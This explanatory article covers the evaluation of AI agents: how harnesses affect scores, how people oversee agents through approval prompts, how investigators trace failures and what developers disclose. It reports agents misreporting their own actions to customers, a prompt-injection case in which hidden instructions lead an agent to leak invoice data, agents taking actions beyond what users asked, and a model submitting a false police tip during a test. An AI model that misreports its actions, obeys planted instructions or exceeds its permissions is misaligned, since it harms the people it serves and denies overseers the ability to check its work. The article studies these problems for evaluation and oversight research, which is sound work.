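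Some failures persisted in every harness. The models often miscounted the 14 days in which a customer may withdraw from a loan, and got only 67% to 71% of these cases right. A harness that calculated the dates in ordinary code might well have fixed this, but none of Huyut's five harnesses calculated them that way.

The result also depends on what the evaluator reads. In 26% of the violations, the agent told the customer that it had not taken an action it had just taken. An evaluator who read only the conversation would have counted these as correct refusals. The tool-call log contained the actions, so in this respect the system was easier to inspect than the model's words alone.

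*Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing a model in several harnesses when evaluating the model itself, and treating the harness as part of what is measured when evaluating a product. A pre-release evaluation often has to cover both the model and the product, because the developer will sell the model in its own products and also let other companies build harnesses for it. Developers publish few safety tests of complete agents, so outsiders often have only the results for the model.

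### Testing for an upper bound

Evaluators can reply that they don't need to test every harness. If the model can't do the dangerous task with the strongest harnesses available, it shouldn't be able to do it with weaker ones. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), takes this approach by calling for tests with the "best presently-available scaffolds" and a version of the model that almost never refuses. This guards against carelessly weak tests, and it would have caught the CORE-Bench problem because Claude Code already existed.

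It can't give a true upper bound, though. Write $s(m, h)$ for the score of model $m$ in harness $h$. If evaluators try harnesses $h_1, \ldots, h_n$, they learn the left-hand side of

$$\max_{i \le n} s(m, h_i) \;\le\; \sup_h s(m, h)$$

where the right-hand side covers every harness that anyone might build. The best tested score is a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's framework accepts this and describes any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), on OpenAI's gpt-oss models, also concedes that its simple harnesses may have understated the models' abilities. The concession matters more for open models, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can put them into a better harness years later. A company that hosts its own model can at least test it again and restrict access.

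Evaluators can add a safety margin, but it is hard to tell from the evidence how large it should be. Switching to Claude Code produced no measurable improvement on METR's tasks but added 36 points on CORE-Bench. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR supplemented test scores by examining the model's reasoning and considering what OpenAI had told it about the model's training and expected abilities. It then extrapolated the trend in time horizons six months ahead, while warning that it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend.

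A strong harness is also the wrong choice for some safety questions. In Huyut's bank, the harness with a reviewer handled the most cases correctly and had the lowest violation rate, 6.4% compared with 9.6% for the same loop without a reviewer. An evaluator who tested only that harness would have missed the higher rate. But the reviewer made the agent use about 1.8 times as many input tokens, so a bank trying to save money might well switch it off.

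## Human approval and interruption in agent use

In METR's tests, the agent has nobody to answer its questions. In everyday use, someone can usually approve a command, edit a file, answer a question or stop the run. These interventions are the term $h_t$ in the loop from the first section, and they change the next context just as a search result does. The person is therefore part of the system, and the hardest part to test, because an engineer can't return a person to an earlier state and repeat the run.

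### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and the company's public API. In Claude Code, Anthropic can link requests into sessions and follow a piece of work from start to finish. The public API covers thousands of other companies' products, but Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which API requests belong together, so the researchers had to examine 998,481 tool calls individually.

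The researchers could not read the underlying conversations for privacy reasons, so a Claude model judged how complex each task was and whether a human was involved. The researchers validated these judgements on internal data where they could. The figures for elapsed time are more reliable because they don't depend on the model's judgements. The researchers also excluded any group of actions that came from too few customers.

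| Claude Code | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% |

"New" means fewer than 50 sessions in the first row and around 10 in the second. The 40% figure is for users who had reached 750 sessions. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

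Experienced users more often let the agent act without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Some of the change may also come from users discovering the setting that stops Claude Code from asking for approval, which it does by default, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have differed from casual users from the start.

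The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January.

Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

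On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks appeared to have some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifying model sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none.

### Why tests before release leave something out

Anthropic concludes that autonomy is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", so tests before release cannot fully describe it. The notation from the first section makes the argument easier to follow. Leaving aside chance in the tool results, the probability of a particular run is

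$$\prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid B(s_t)) \; q(h_t \mid v(s_t, y_t))$$

where $v$ is what the product displays to the user and $q$ describes how that user responds. The model contributes $p_\theta$, the product contributes $B$ and $v$, and the user contributes $q$. A tester has to assume some $q$, often a user who never responds, whereas real users differ from one another and change with experience.

Anthropic's main evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when a new model came out. This is only moderately convincing, because the curve is a seven-day average, and a jump would look like a slope if users moved to new models at different times. The later decline supports the argument better. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. Anthropic suspects that the new users, and a return from holiday projects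 to more limited work tasks, changed the mix of users and tasks.

Anthropic also infers that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, while the longest turns in Claude Code last about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers are not comparable, because a time horizon measures how long a task takes a human, and an agent may finish the same task much faster.

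*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives another reason testing falls short. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance. Tests can still show that a model can do something dangerous, but how often a product will do it depends partly on who is monitoring it.

Anthropic recommends that policymakers not require a human to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its study also did not measure how many errors users missed, which would require experiments in which researchers know which actions are bad.

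### How well people catch errors

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested approval prompts on 80 volunteers. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note with hidden instructions leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

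Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
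| The same facts, linked to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The final improvement, from the log to the linked version, may be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either interface.

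In real use, unsafe requests are much rarer than one in two. If they were one in a hundred and reviewers behaved as they did here, about 95% of refusals under any of the four interfaces would block legitimate requests. A reviewer who noticed this would probably refuse less often.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action let through 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the request, or 40%. Some were fairly harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 people allowed and may well have welcomed. But 12 people let the assistant read private messages.

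Another group wrote standing rules in advance and let through about 60%. Of their 140 rules, 114 required the assistant to ask for approval, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. Yan assigned some late recruits directly to this group, so the comparison is not fully randomised. People in all the groups reported a high sense of control.

Users who can program also miss errors in an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functionality, yet they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out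 of 5.

More detail about an agent's work doesn't necessarily help people oversee it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that operates a web browser. One participant used the agent to order a pizza with two side dishes. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two. In the last study, a redesigned interface helped people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old interface.

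These are small studies, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most controlled research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks. People at work know more about their own projects than volunteers know about an invented invoice, and they see far more prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who turn on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. At 38.6 seconds each, the time reviewers spent with a full log, 200 prompts would take over two hours.

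### What the record of an intervention hides

A log usually records an approval as a single event, whether the user checked the action carefully or clicked out of habit. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 agent users. Only 3 read approval prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

An investigator who counts refusals can't easily tell a careful reviewer from a user who approves everything. Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are bad, and a careful reviewer catches 80% of those and approves everything else. The reviewer then approves 98.4% of actions, and the chance of 20 approvals in a row is $0.984^{20} \approx 72\%$. For a user who approves everything, the chance is 100%, so a log of 20 approvals is only weak evidence of which kind of user produced it.

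On-screen activity is also a poor guide to how well someone is reviewing, because a better reviewer could look idle in a log of keystrokes alone. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants who fixed the hidden defect spent 62% of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, while those who missed it spent 43%. Participants who fixed the defect also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8.

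Edits cause a different problem because they affect every later context. If a shop employee rewrites the refund assistant's draft to say that the customer has extended returns, the assistant will treat this as established and may grant a refund three steps later that follows sensibly from the edited text. A trace that stores the final text without marking who wrote which words makes the mistake look like the model's. The engineers could delete the employee's sentence and rerun the model repeatedly, but this wouldn't show what the employee would have done at the later steps. People also change between attempts. Participants in the programming study caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer's recent experience affects what the system does.

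Corrections, finally, can hide a fault from the statistics. If the assistant proposes a wrong refund in a share $p$ of cases and staff catch a share $d$ of those, the shop's accounts show only

$$p(1-d)$$

Suppose one assistant proposes a wrong refund in 10% of cases and a reviewer catches 90% of those errors ($p = 10\%$, $d = 90\%$). The shop then pays a wrong refund in 1% of cases. The result is the same if a second assistant is wrong in 2% of cases and the reviewer catches half of those errors ($p = 2\%$, $d = 50\%$). The shop's accounts therefore don't show which assistant makes more errors. If the shop stops checking, the first assistant will issue five times as many wrong refunds as the second.

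According to Anthropic's internal figures, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent probably improved, since success rose while people helped less often. But the success rate reflects the combined performance of employees and agent, and the employees may also have learned to give better instructions.

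### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over the automated system involved. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

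One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators estimated it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that others had designed the control room, ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and regulated maintenance poorly.

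The volunteers who approved "report.csv" after reading a short description were in a similar position. In a real company, the log would record which employee authorised the leak. It might not record that the product showed the employee only a short description, even though better information more than halved the rate of unsafe approvals in the experiment.

Elish's concept fits less well when users switch on automatic approval themselves, because they know that nobody will check each action and they could have chosen otherwise. But their only practical alternative may be to answer hundreds of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. Of these 105, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files, with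 some involving both. How much blame a person deserves therefore depends on what they could see, how much time they had, and whether they could still stop the action. An investigator can judge this only if the log records what was on the screen as well as the click.

### What a checkpoint is still good for

Human approval can be defended on the grounds that an imperfect check is better than none. Even with the barest prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, and Yan's participants blocked 60% of the excessive actions when each action needed their approval. Some of those refusals would have prevented real harm, such as a leak or the permanent loss of a file. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight for some systems.

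Hossain and colleagues also built an automatic checkpoint, a gate that tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks actions that break the user's stated restriction. In 120 runs with planted attacks, the gate cut the number in which one agent did something forbidden from 52 to 6. It also reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed from 104 to 100 out of 120. When parts of the record were missing and the gate blocked every uncertain case, the completion rate fell to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person with a note of what is missing, so that people review fewer and harder decisions.

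A checkpoint also creates a record, with a time and a name, that helps anyone who later has to reconstruct a run, but the record does not alert anyone by itself. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay "unacceptable". The police website had marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Both organisations had the tip in their records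 for the 81 days before Anthropic told the police, who found their copy once they knew to look for it.

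## Failure traces: finding the step that went wrong

The record of a run, called a trace, is the sequence of its inputs, outputs, tool calls and results. An investigator who has the complete trace of a failed run still has to work out which part of the system caused the failure, and at which step. Researchers call this task failure attribution. A person could read the refund assistant's three steps in a minute or two, but the 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026) average 156 steps, so developers would like a language model to read such traces.

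Most of the research concerns multi-agent systems. In these systems, the harness gives each agent its own role and instructions and passes messages between the agents. One agent might plan, another search the web and another check the results. The same model often plays every role.

### Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for finding the agent and step responsible for a failure. The benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer research questions. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The labelling took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes a run, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

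By their definition, a mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{correcting the mistake at step } t \text{ makes the run succeed}\}$$

The minimum means that the earliest such mistake counts if there are several. The definition is unclear about what happens after the correction. In the paper, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this makes the first mistake in any run decisive, however small, because correcting it also removes every later mistake. If the later agents instead behave as they normally would, which mistake counts as decisive depends partly on chance.

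Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the agent and the step responsible for each failure. It read the whole log at once, or one step at a time until it noticed an error, or half of the log, then half of that half, and so on. Its highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. On the shorter runs, when it read the whole log at once, it found the right step about 13% of the time, compared with 19% for random guessing.

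Those scores are now out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on part of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra found the step that went wrong in 52% of the short runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39% of the long ones. Judging by the percentages, there were only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so 39% is 11 runs.

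A model that is unreliable at explaining single failures can still be useful across many runs. Across all the runs of one system, GPT-4o correctly identified the agent that most often caused failures, regardless of how it read the logs. That helps an engineer decide which agent to improve, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to know about one refund.

Who&When's logs also omit the exact context each agent received, recording only what the agents wrote, and a better model cannot overcome this weakness. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the 184 failures (about 39) from outputs alone. For example, an agent that reports the wrong delivery date may have misread the right date or received the wrong one, and its message is the same in both cases.

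### TraceElephant: a stricter definition and fuller traces

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of their own, TraceElephant, which records both sides of every step:

$$o_t = (x_t, y_t, a_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $y_t$ the output and $a_t$ the component that acted. (A component can be an agent, or a part of a single agent's harness such as its planner.) The decisive step is the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable:

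$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{every feasible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\}$$

The component at fault is whichever one acted at $t^*$.

Suppose an agent invents a fact at step $t$ and a verifier fails to catch it at step $t+2$. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the verifier, because the run was still recoverable until the verifier missed the error. Under the Who&When definition, the failure is attributed to step $t$, because it is the earlier of the two steps where a correction would have saved the run. Two experts could therefore label the same trace differently and both be correct under their own definitions.

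The rule about verifiers matters more than the formula in deciding which step was at fault. A language model's output is random, so some possible continuation nearly always succeeds, if only because a later agent happens to look the fact up again. In practice, annotators decide that a failure has become inevitable when the component responsible for catching it has failed to do so. They therefore need to know what each component was responsible for. In the refund case, the harness checked only that £120 was below the limit for automatic refunds. It wasn't responsible for comparing the delivery date with the returns policy, so the fault stays with an earlier step. If the shop had made it responsible for that comparison, the harness would be at fault, even though every step before the check would be the same.

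TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs out of 380 that the researchers collected. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, produced 85 of the failed runs. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed group of specialists, produced 91, and SWE-Agent, the coding harness that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard also used, produced 44. GPT-4o was again the judge, and it received either the correct answer to the task or the software test results.

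| How the judge worked | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole trace at once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Read step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Halved the trace repeatedly | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Looked up parts of the trace as needed | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Also re-ran the system to test its suspicions | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The method that looked up parts of the trace found the right step in about 67 of the 220 runs. When it wasn't given the correct answer to the task, its accuracy fell to 59.1% for finding the component at fault and 26.1% for finding the step. Newer judges would probably do better, as they did on Who&When.

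Mistakes made early in a run were often the hardest to find. In Magentic-One's traces, the judge found the faulty step in 8% of cases when it was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, whereas a failed download appears in the log at once.

### What the missing inputs cost

Chen and colleagues measured the value of a full trace by removing parts of it and rerunning the same judge. "Metadata" here means the description of the system, including its agents, prompts, tools and code.

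| What the judge saw | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The paper's headline result is that full traces improve accuracy "by up to 76%". This is a relative gain in finding the step:

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.17}{0.17} \approx 0.76$$

The absolute gain is 13 percentage points, or roughly 30 more runs out of 220. At one point the paper also mistakenly calls the 76% an "accuracy drop", but a fall from 0.30 to 0.17 is a drop of 43%.

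Removing the metadata lowers the score by 7 points and removing the inputs lowers it by 11, but removing both lowers it by 13 rather than 18. The two probably overlap, because an agent's instructions appear in the system description and again in the input to each call. The inputs are more useful to a developer who can store only one.

### Testing a suspicion by running the system again

The judge in the last row of the methods table, which could intervene, named up to three suspect steps and predicted what the agent would have done without each mistake. The researchers then replayed the run, changed the input at the suspect step to steer the agent away from the mistake, and observed the next three steps. If the behaviour improved as predicted, this supported the judge's diagnosis.

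This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a relative gain of 10%. The gain is small, and the test is also weak. The researchers stopped after three steps because many failures came from the system's design, so even a good correction might not save the task. The test therefore checks only whether a step was faulty, while the Who&When definition requires that fixing the step would have led to success.

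Replaying has other limits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the world may change between attempts. For example, a replay of the refund run in June might retrieve a different order record from the database. The paper also warns that counterfactual reasoning tests an attribution without proving it.

### MP-Bench and the case against a single cause

TraceElephant's annotators agreed fairly well before they discussed their labels. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.667 are too low even for tentative conclusions, and the step score was just below that threshold. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed. The paper reports that three people split the runs evenly, but not how many runs more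 than one of them labelled, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Yeonjun In, Kim and colleagues (2026), argues that this kind of consensus hides real disagreement. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently labelled every step of 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as a failure, all three marked only 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The paper reports disagreement in up to about 60% of cases and concludes that many failures have no single cause.

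An example from the paper shows how experts can disagree about which step went wrong. An agent begins a task by writing code. One expert thinks it should have searched the web first and marks this step as the failure, while another considers code a reasonable start and marks a later step. They can't settle the question by reading the log, because they disagree about what a good run would have looked like.

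The experts had different tasks in the two studies, which may explain why the results look incompatible with TraceElephant's. TraceElephant's annotators chose one decisive step per run. MP-Bench's annotators were instructed to judge each action as correct or incorrect and to mark every repetition of the same failure. Suppose three experts read a 15-step run and all believe that step 8 caused it to fail. One of them also marks a clumsy search at step 3, and another marks a badly worded summary at step 12. They agree on the decisive step, but two of the three marked steps have only one vote each.

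The 60% figure also has a particular base. A step with one or two votes out of three divides exactly two of the three possible pairs of experts, so the average pair disagrees on

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times (27.8\% + 56.1\%) \approx 56\%$$

of the marked steps. This fits the reported "up to about 60%", which suggests that the figure leaves out all the steps that everyone considered fine. It is a proportion of disputed or condemned steps, not of failed runs.

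So both sets of results can be true, which resolves much of the conflict but not all of it. An alpha of 0.64 indicates considerable disagreement even about the single decisive step, and a consensus reached through discussion can still be wrong. Neither group tested this directly by having the same experts mark every wrong action in a run and then choose the decisive one.

Some failures also can't be attributed to a single step. When the stored note and the instruction to honour it together cause a wrong refund, choosing the earlier one is only a convention. *DoVer* (2025) points out that some of the Who&When logs contain several attempts at the same task, each with its own error. Under TraceElephant's definition, normally only an error in the last attempt can be decisive, because failure is not inevitable while the system can still try again. Some causes lie outside the agent's steps. *Tracing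 Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

Researchers can be sure which step caused a failure if they plant the error themselves. The benchmark Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 runs according to *LongRCA Bench*, puts an error into one step of each run. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the planted errors are too easy to recognise. A classifier that read the agent's reasoning one step at a time, without seeing the rest of the run, picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the agent systems. A judge may therefore score well on this benchmark just by spotting odd wording.

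In and colleagues propose that a model should produce a ranked list of suspect steps with reasons. They compared such lists with the experts' on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, against 0.31 and 0.13 for random lists. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because a list gets credit for finding some of the marked steps, while benchmarks that require an exact answer give no partial credit. A list is still more useful to someone repairing a system. An engineer can check three suspects, and fixing a clumsy search is worthwhile even if it wasn't decisive. Someone deciding who should pay for the wrong refund needs a narrower answer, and the definition used to reach it should be public.

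### Why a better view of the model is not enough

Existing interpretability techniques work well on individual components, as Zhu and colleagues accept. Their main objection remains that the separate explanations don't combine.

Even a good trace of one run may not reveal why a step failed, because a product serves many users at once and their requests compete for the same resources. Suppose a shop's order database times out because hundreds of other customers are using it, and the shop's assistant then grants a refund without having seen the delivery date. The trace of that run would contain the timeout but not the traffic that caused it.

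Their paper is a review and position statement with no experiments. It argues that nobody can explain a system's failures by adding up explanations of its parts, but it doesn't test this by having engineers diagnose real failures with and without interpretability tools. Its claim that models' accounts of their own reasoning can be unfaithful is better supported, by other researchers' experiments. The objection to Shapley values is partly right. If a system works only when all $n$ parts are present, the Shapley value is well defined and gives each part a share of $1/n$, but equal shares don't help anyone find a fault.

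Zheng and colleagues provide evidence on the other side by using interpretability to read traces. They ran small open models on Who&When logs and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the models' internal activations to recognise the faulty step. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of short runs and 28.6% of long runs, compared with 14.3% and 7.1% for the best prompt. The probe's result on short runs was close to the 52% that the far larger GPT-5.6 Terra achieved by answering directly. The researchers conclude that the small models contain information about the faulty step that does not appear in their answers.

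The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learned from labelled examples while the prompted model had none. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that raw activations separate the root cause from other steps only to a limited degree. But Zheng and colleagues then connected the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step with the parts that write the answer. This raised the accuracy of Qwen's own answers on short runs to 30.2%, so at least some of the information was usable. Interpretability may therefore make judges better at reading traces, but it can't supply an input that nobody recorded.

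### What a useful trace contains

For each step, TraceElephant stores the full input, the output, the component that acted, and the name, arguments, result and status of any tool call. For each run, it stores the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's code. The researchers collected most of this without changing the agents, by placing a small program between each system and its model to copy every request and response.

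*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* would add each step's obligations, which an investigator needs in order to apply the rule about verifiers. The earlier cases suggest also keeping an exact copy of the context the model received, since the Claude Code caching bug would be visible only there. Where people approve or edit an agent's work, the trace also needs to include what was on their screen and which words they wrote.

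Many companies already have software for collecting traces, and the open-source project OpenTelemetry sets common formats for it. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists what a program should record about a model call. (A span is the record of one operation, such as a model call or a search.) The table compares what someone investigating the refund needs with the default settings.

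| Information | Use in the refund case | OpenTelemetry's default |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, settings, token counts | Replaying the call on the same model | Recorded where available |
| System prompt and messages | Finding the note and the "keep the customer happy" line | Off |
| Model output | Seeing which action the model requested | Off |
| Tool arguments and results | Finding the delivery date of the replacement cable | Off |
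| Text of retrieved documents | Finding last year's returns policy | Off |
| A person's approval of a tool call | Finding out who allowed the payment | No field for it in the tool-call record |

A trace with these defaults shows that a model call happened, how long it took and how many tokens it used. TraceElephant's judge found the right step 17% of the time from output-only logs, which contain more than this trace does. A developer can turn on most of the missing items, but only before the failure.

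Even then, the trace can have gaps. A separate record of retrieved documents needs only an identifier and a relevance score for each one, so it may not include the text itself. If the shop has since replaced the policy page, the identifier leads to the new text. The recorded model name can also be misleading, as it was with DeepSeek R1.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for an agent's name, identifier and version, which help to show whether two runs used the same configuration. All of these conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry has moved them to their own repository, according to its *Generative AI semantic conventions*, and the software company TrueFoundry notes that their status there is still "Development". Products can therefore differ in what they record and still claim to follow the standard.

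### Storage and privacy

OpenTelemetry leaves the text out by default because it is large and often sensitive, and regulations may restrict who can see it.

The size grows faster than one might expect, because the harness resends the whole conversation on every call. If each of $n$ steps adds $k$ tokens, saving every context in full takes

$$k + 2k + \cdots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. For a run of 156 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, this comes to about 24.5 million tokens, or roughly 100 megabytes at four bytes per token. Saving each new piece of text once takes only 312,000 tokens, about a megabyte. The cheaper method works as long as the harness also logs which pieces went into each context. Otherwise an investigator who rebuilds the context from the pieces will assume that the model saw everything, which is the assumption that was false in the Claude Code bug.

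Privacy is a harder problem. Chen and colleagues avoided most of it by using public test questions and a browser with no personal history. They also removed file paths and possible personal identifiers, and inspected each trace by hand before releasing it. A shop can't avoid the problem this way, because its traces contain real customers' names, orders and complaints. Redaction protects those customers but may remove the evidence, because the line "customer has extended returns" is both personal information and a possible cause of the error.

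For products in use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. Engineers can then monitor speed and errors without reading anyone's messages, and the shop can restrict the text to the few people who investigate failures. The shop also has to decide how long to keep the text, subject to any legal duty such as the EU AI Act's rules on logs. Deleting it after 30 days would protect customers, but then nobody could have explained a refund in May that depended on a note from March.

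## The 2025 AI Agent Index: what developers disclose about their systems

A shop that buys an assistant can keep only the traces that the product makes available. To learn what those traces are, or whether anyone has tested the product as a whole, the shop usually has to rely on what the developer publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) collects this information for 30 widely used agents, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio.

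The 2025 AI Agent Index covers 30 products chosen from 95 candidates. A product qualified if it could carry out a task over several steps with little supervision, change things on a computer, and work without the customer having to program it. It also had to attract wide public interest or come from a valuable or prominent developer. Products for a single field, such as legal analysis, did not qualify. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications with tools, five operate a web browser or a device, and 13 are platforms on which companies build agents for their own work.

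Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, and a second person checked every entry. They used only public information up to 31 December 2025 and ran no tests. Even for open-source agents, they read the documentation but not the code. Developers had four weeks to correct the draft entries. About a quarter replied, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

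### What "none found" means

The annotators wrote "none" if a source confirmed that a product lacked something, and "none found" if they could find no public information. A "none found" for outside testing could mean that nobody tested the product, that someone did but the developer kept the results private, or that the annotators missed a report, for example one in a language other than English or Mandarin. The entry therefore shows only that a careful outsider probably can't find out whether the product was tested, not that it is untested or unsafe.

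The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). Most of the gaps are in the eight fields on safety and evaluation, where 135 of 240 entries are empty (56%), compared with about 8% in the other fields. One of the eight fields lists known incidents, and an empty entry there may mean that the product has had none. Eight of the 30 products have a known incident or reported security concern, so this field accounts for at most 22 of the gaps. Without it, at least 113 of the remaining 210 safety and evaluation entries are empty (54%).

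Claude Code is the only product with information in all eight fields. Manus, a general-purpose agent, has information in only one. Manus is one of the eight products with known incidents or concerns, so its one entry presumably describes an incident rather than its safeguards.

Staufer and colleagues see a gap between what developers publish about their agents' abilities and what they publish about safety. Of the 30 agents, nine have published benchmark results, five have published results from internal safety tests, and seven have public information on outside testing. But the difference between nine and five is small, and most agents have neither benchmark results nor internal safety results.

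### Cards for models and cards for products

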